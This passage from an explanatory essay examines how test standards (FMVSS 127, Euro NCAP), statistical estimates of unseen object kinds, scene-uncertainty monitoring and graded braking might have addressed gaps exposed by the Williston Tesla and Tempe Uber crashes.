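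The Williston crash is a less clear case. Tesla could have written that its emergency braking didn't cover crossing traffic and that the driver was responsible for watching for it. Documenting the gap would have been an improvement, but the car would have behaved the same way. Whether a reviewer accepted the exclusion would have depended on the evidence that drivers actually watched the road. A documented argument also helps only if someone checks it well, and a company under pressure to launch has an incentive to find its own argument convincing.

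### Crossing vehicles, pedestrians and darkness in the tests

Unlike the standards, official tests set specific requirements. In 2024 NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles. Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, so in 2026 no car yet had to meet the rule. The main association of carmakers in the US challenged it in federal court in January 2025.

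The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) has no legal force, but its star ratings influence buyers and therefore manufacturers. It has added scenarios more quickly:

| Situation | US standard No. 127 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead in the same lane | Stopped, slower or braking, at up to 62 mph | Tested |
| Vehicle turning across the car's path | Not covered | Tested since 2020 |
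| Vehicle crossing straight ahead | Not covered | Tested since 2023 |
| Pedestrian crossing | Adult and child dummies, at up to about 40 mph | Adult and child dummies |
| Darkness | Pedestrian tests with low and high beams | Pedestrian tests at night |
| Person pushing a bicycle | Not covered | No standard scenario |

The American rule would not have exposed the Williston gap. Its vehicle tests use a target in the same lane as the car and facing the same way, so they exclude a crossing trailer. These are essentially the rear-end situations that the 2011 braking project kept because the technology of the time could handle them.

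Euro NCAP's crossing tests come closer to the missing requirement. Neither car in NHTSA's track tests after the Williston crash responded effectively to crossing targets, so a similar test before the crash would have revealed the problem. But Euro NCAP uses a dummy car at city speeds. A manufacturer could pass by teaching its software to recognize the side of a car, and the software might still miss the long side of a trailer, with open space underneath, when traveling at 74 mph.

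Uber's software in the Tempe crash might have passed a standard pedestrian test. The dummies in these tests walk, run, stand or ride a bicycle. If the software had labeled a walking dummy as a pedestrian throughout, it could have predicted the crossing by extrapolating the dummy's motion, even though it couldn't assign a goal of jaywalking. Thatcham Research's dummy pushing a bicycle would have tested the classifier much better, but it was built after the crash, to resemble it.

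The US standard is also limited by speed. It requires some automatic braking for pedestrians at up to about 45 mph, just above the speed of Uber's SUV, but its tests for avoiding contact only go up to about 40 mph.

A test list is therefore a set of assumed scenarios, like those that left the gaps, but it is better because it is public and critics can point out what is missing. Manufacturers may still treat it as the whole requirement. Regulators could reduce that risk by varying the targets, angles and speeds without announcing the combinations in advance, though carmakers would reasonably complain that they can't design for a test they haven't seen.

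### No list can be complete

All these remedies face the objection that any list of classes or scenarios is finite, while the variety of things on roads is open-ended. After engineers add crossing trailers and people pushing bicycles to the list, something else will still be missing, and they may learn about it only from another crash.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't say how much is missing, and that can be estimated. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before:

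*P*(new kind) ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

Here *N* is the number of observations so far and *n*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose a test fleet has logged 100,000 objects in or near its path, and 20 kinds of object appeared only once. The next object then has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a new kind. If the fleet encounters 200 such objects a day, it should encounter a new kind about every 25 days.

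The estimate assumes that future roads resemble past ones, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds of object are. It also requires someone to sort the unfamiliar objects into kinds. If they are all logged as "other", almost no kinds will appear only once, and the list will look complete. Still, the estimate gives a developer a rough idea of how often a fleet will meet a new kind of object, which a count of crash-free miles doesn't.

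The usual way to handle situations missing from the written requirements is to limit where the system operates. This works if the missing situation is specific to a type of road, as crossing trucks largely are. It helps much less with people crossing city streets, or with stopped vehicles like those in the BlueCruise crashes.

Another answer is to monitor for signs that the software can't interpret a scene reliably. There was a clear sign in Tempe, where the system changed Herzberg's class 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, and again at about 3.8 seconds. A monitor that flagged any nearby object whose class had changed three times within two seconds would have reacted when the SUV was still about 72 meters away, without having to identify her. This rule was devised in hindsight, and it might have fired constantly, because the labels of distant objects change often. Uber could have checked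 this on its recordings.

Monitoring would have been less useful at Williston. The car's records show no detection of the truck, and so no change of class for a monitor to detect. A monitor would have had to flag the camera image itself as unusual, and it might not have done so for a pale panel above an apparently open road.

### The cost of caution

The strongest answer to the objection is to require safe behavior toward anything the system can't identify. The list of classes could then stay incomplete, since the system would respond cautiously by default to anything not on it, but it would also sometimes brake when there was no hazard.

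Suppose the software checks for obstacles ten times a second. At 60 mph, that makes 600 checks per mile. To brake needlessly no more than once in 100,000 miles, it must raise no more than one false alarm in 60 million checks. (Errors in successive checks tend to occur together, so this is only a rough guide.) At that rate, a typical American driver, who drives 13,000 miles a year, would experience a needless stop about once in seven or eight years. A fleet of a million cars driven that much would still make about 350 such stops a day, some of which could cause rear-end collisions.

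Drivers notice when false braking is more frequent. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. The complaints don't measure the true rate, because many owners don't report unexpected braking and some of the reported braking may have been justified. But they do show why Uber, Tesla and Ford all accepted some missed hazards in exchange for less false braking.

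But safe behavior can be gentler than an emergency stop. If the SUV in Tempe had started braking 3.8 seconds before the impact at 3 m/s², less than half of Uber's limit, it would have been about 8 meters short of Herzberg's path when she left its lane. This calculation uses NTSB's measurements and Uber's original limit on how quickly braking could build up, and assumes that she kept walking at the same pace. The car wouldn't have needed to stop or to classify her as a pedestrian. Braking this gently for a false alarm causes a delay of a few seconds and some annoyance.

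A graded response like this depends on early detection, so it suits objects that the system detects but can't identify. It causes little disruption in a city at 45 mph. On a highway, a car that slowed for every uncertain radar return at 74 mph would endanger the traffic behind it, and stopping distances are long enough that mild braking may achieve little. The response also can't help with an object that the sensors never report, which is what the records suggest happened at Williston. Preventing that crash would have required an earlier requirement, that the system detect anything blocking the car's path up to the height of its roof, from far enough away to stop.
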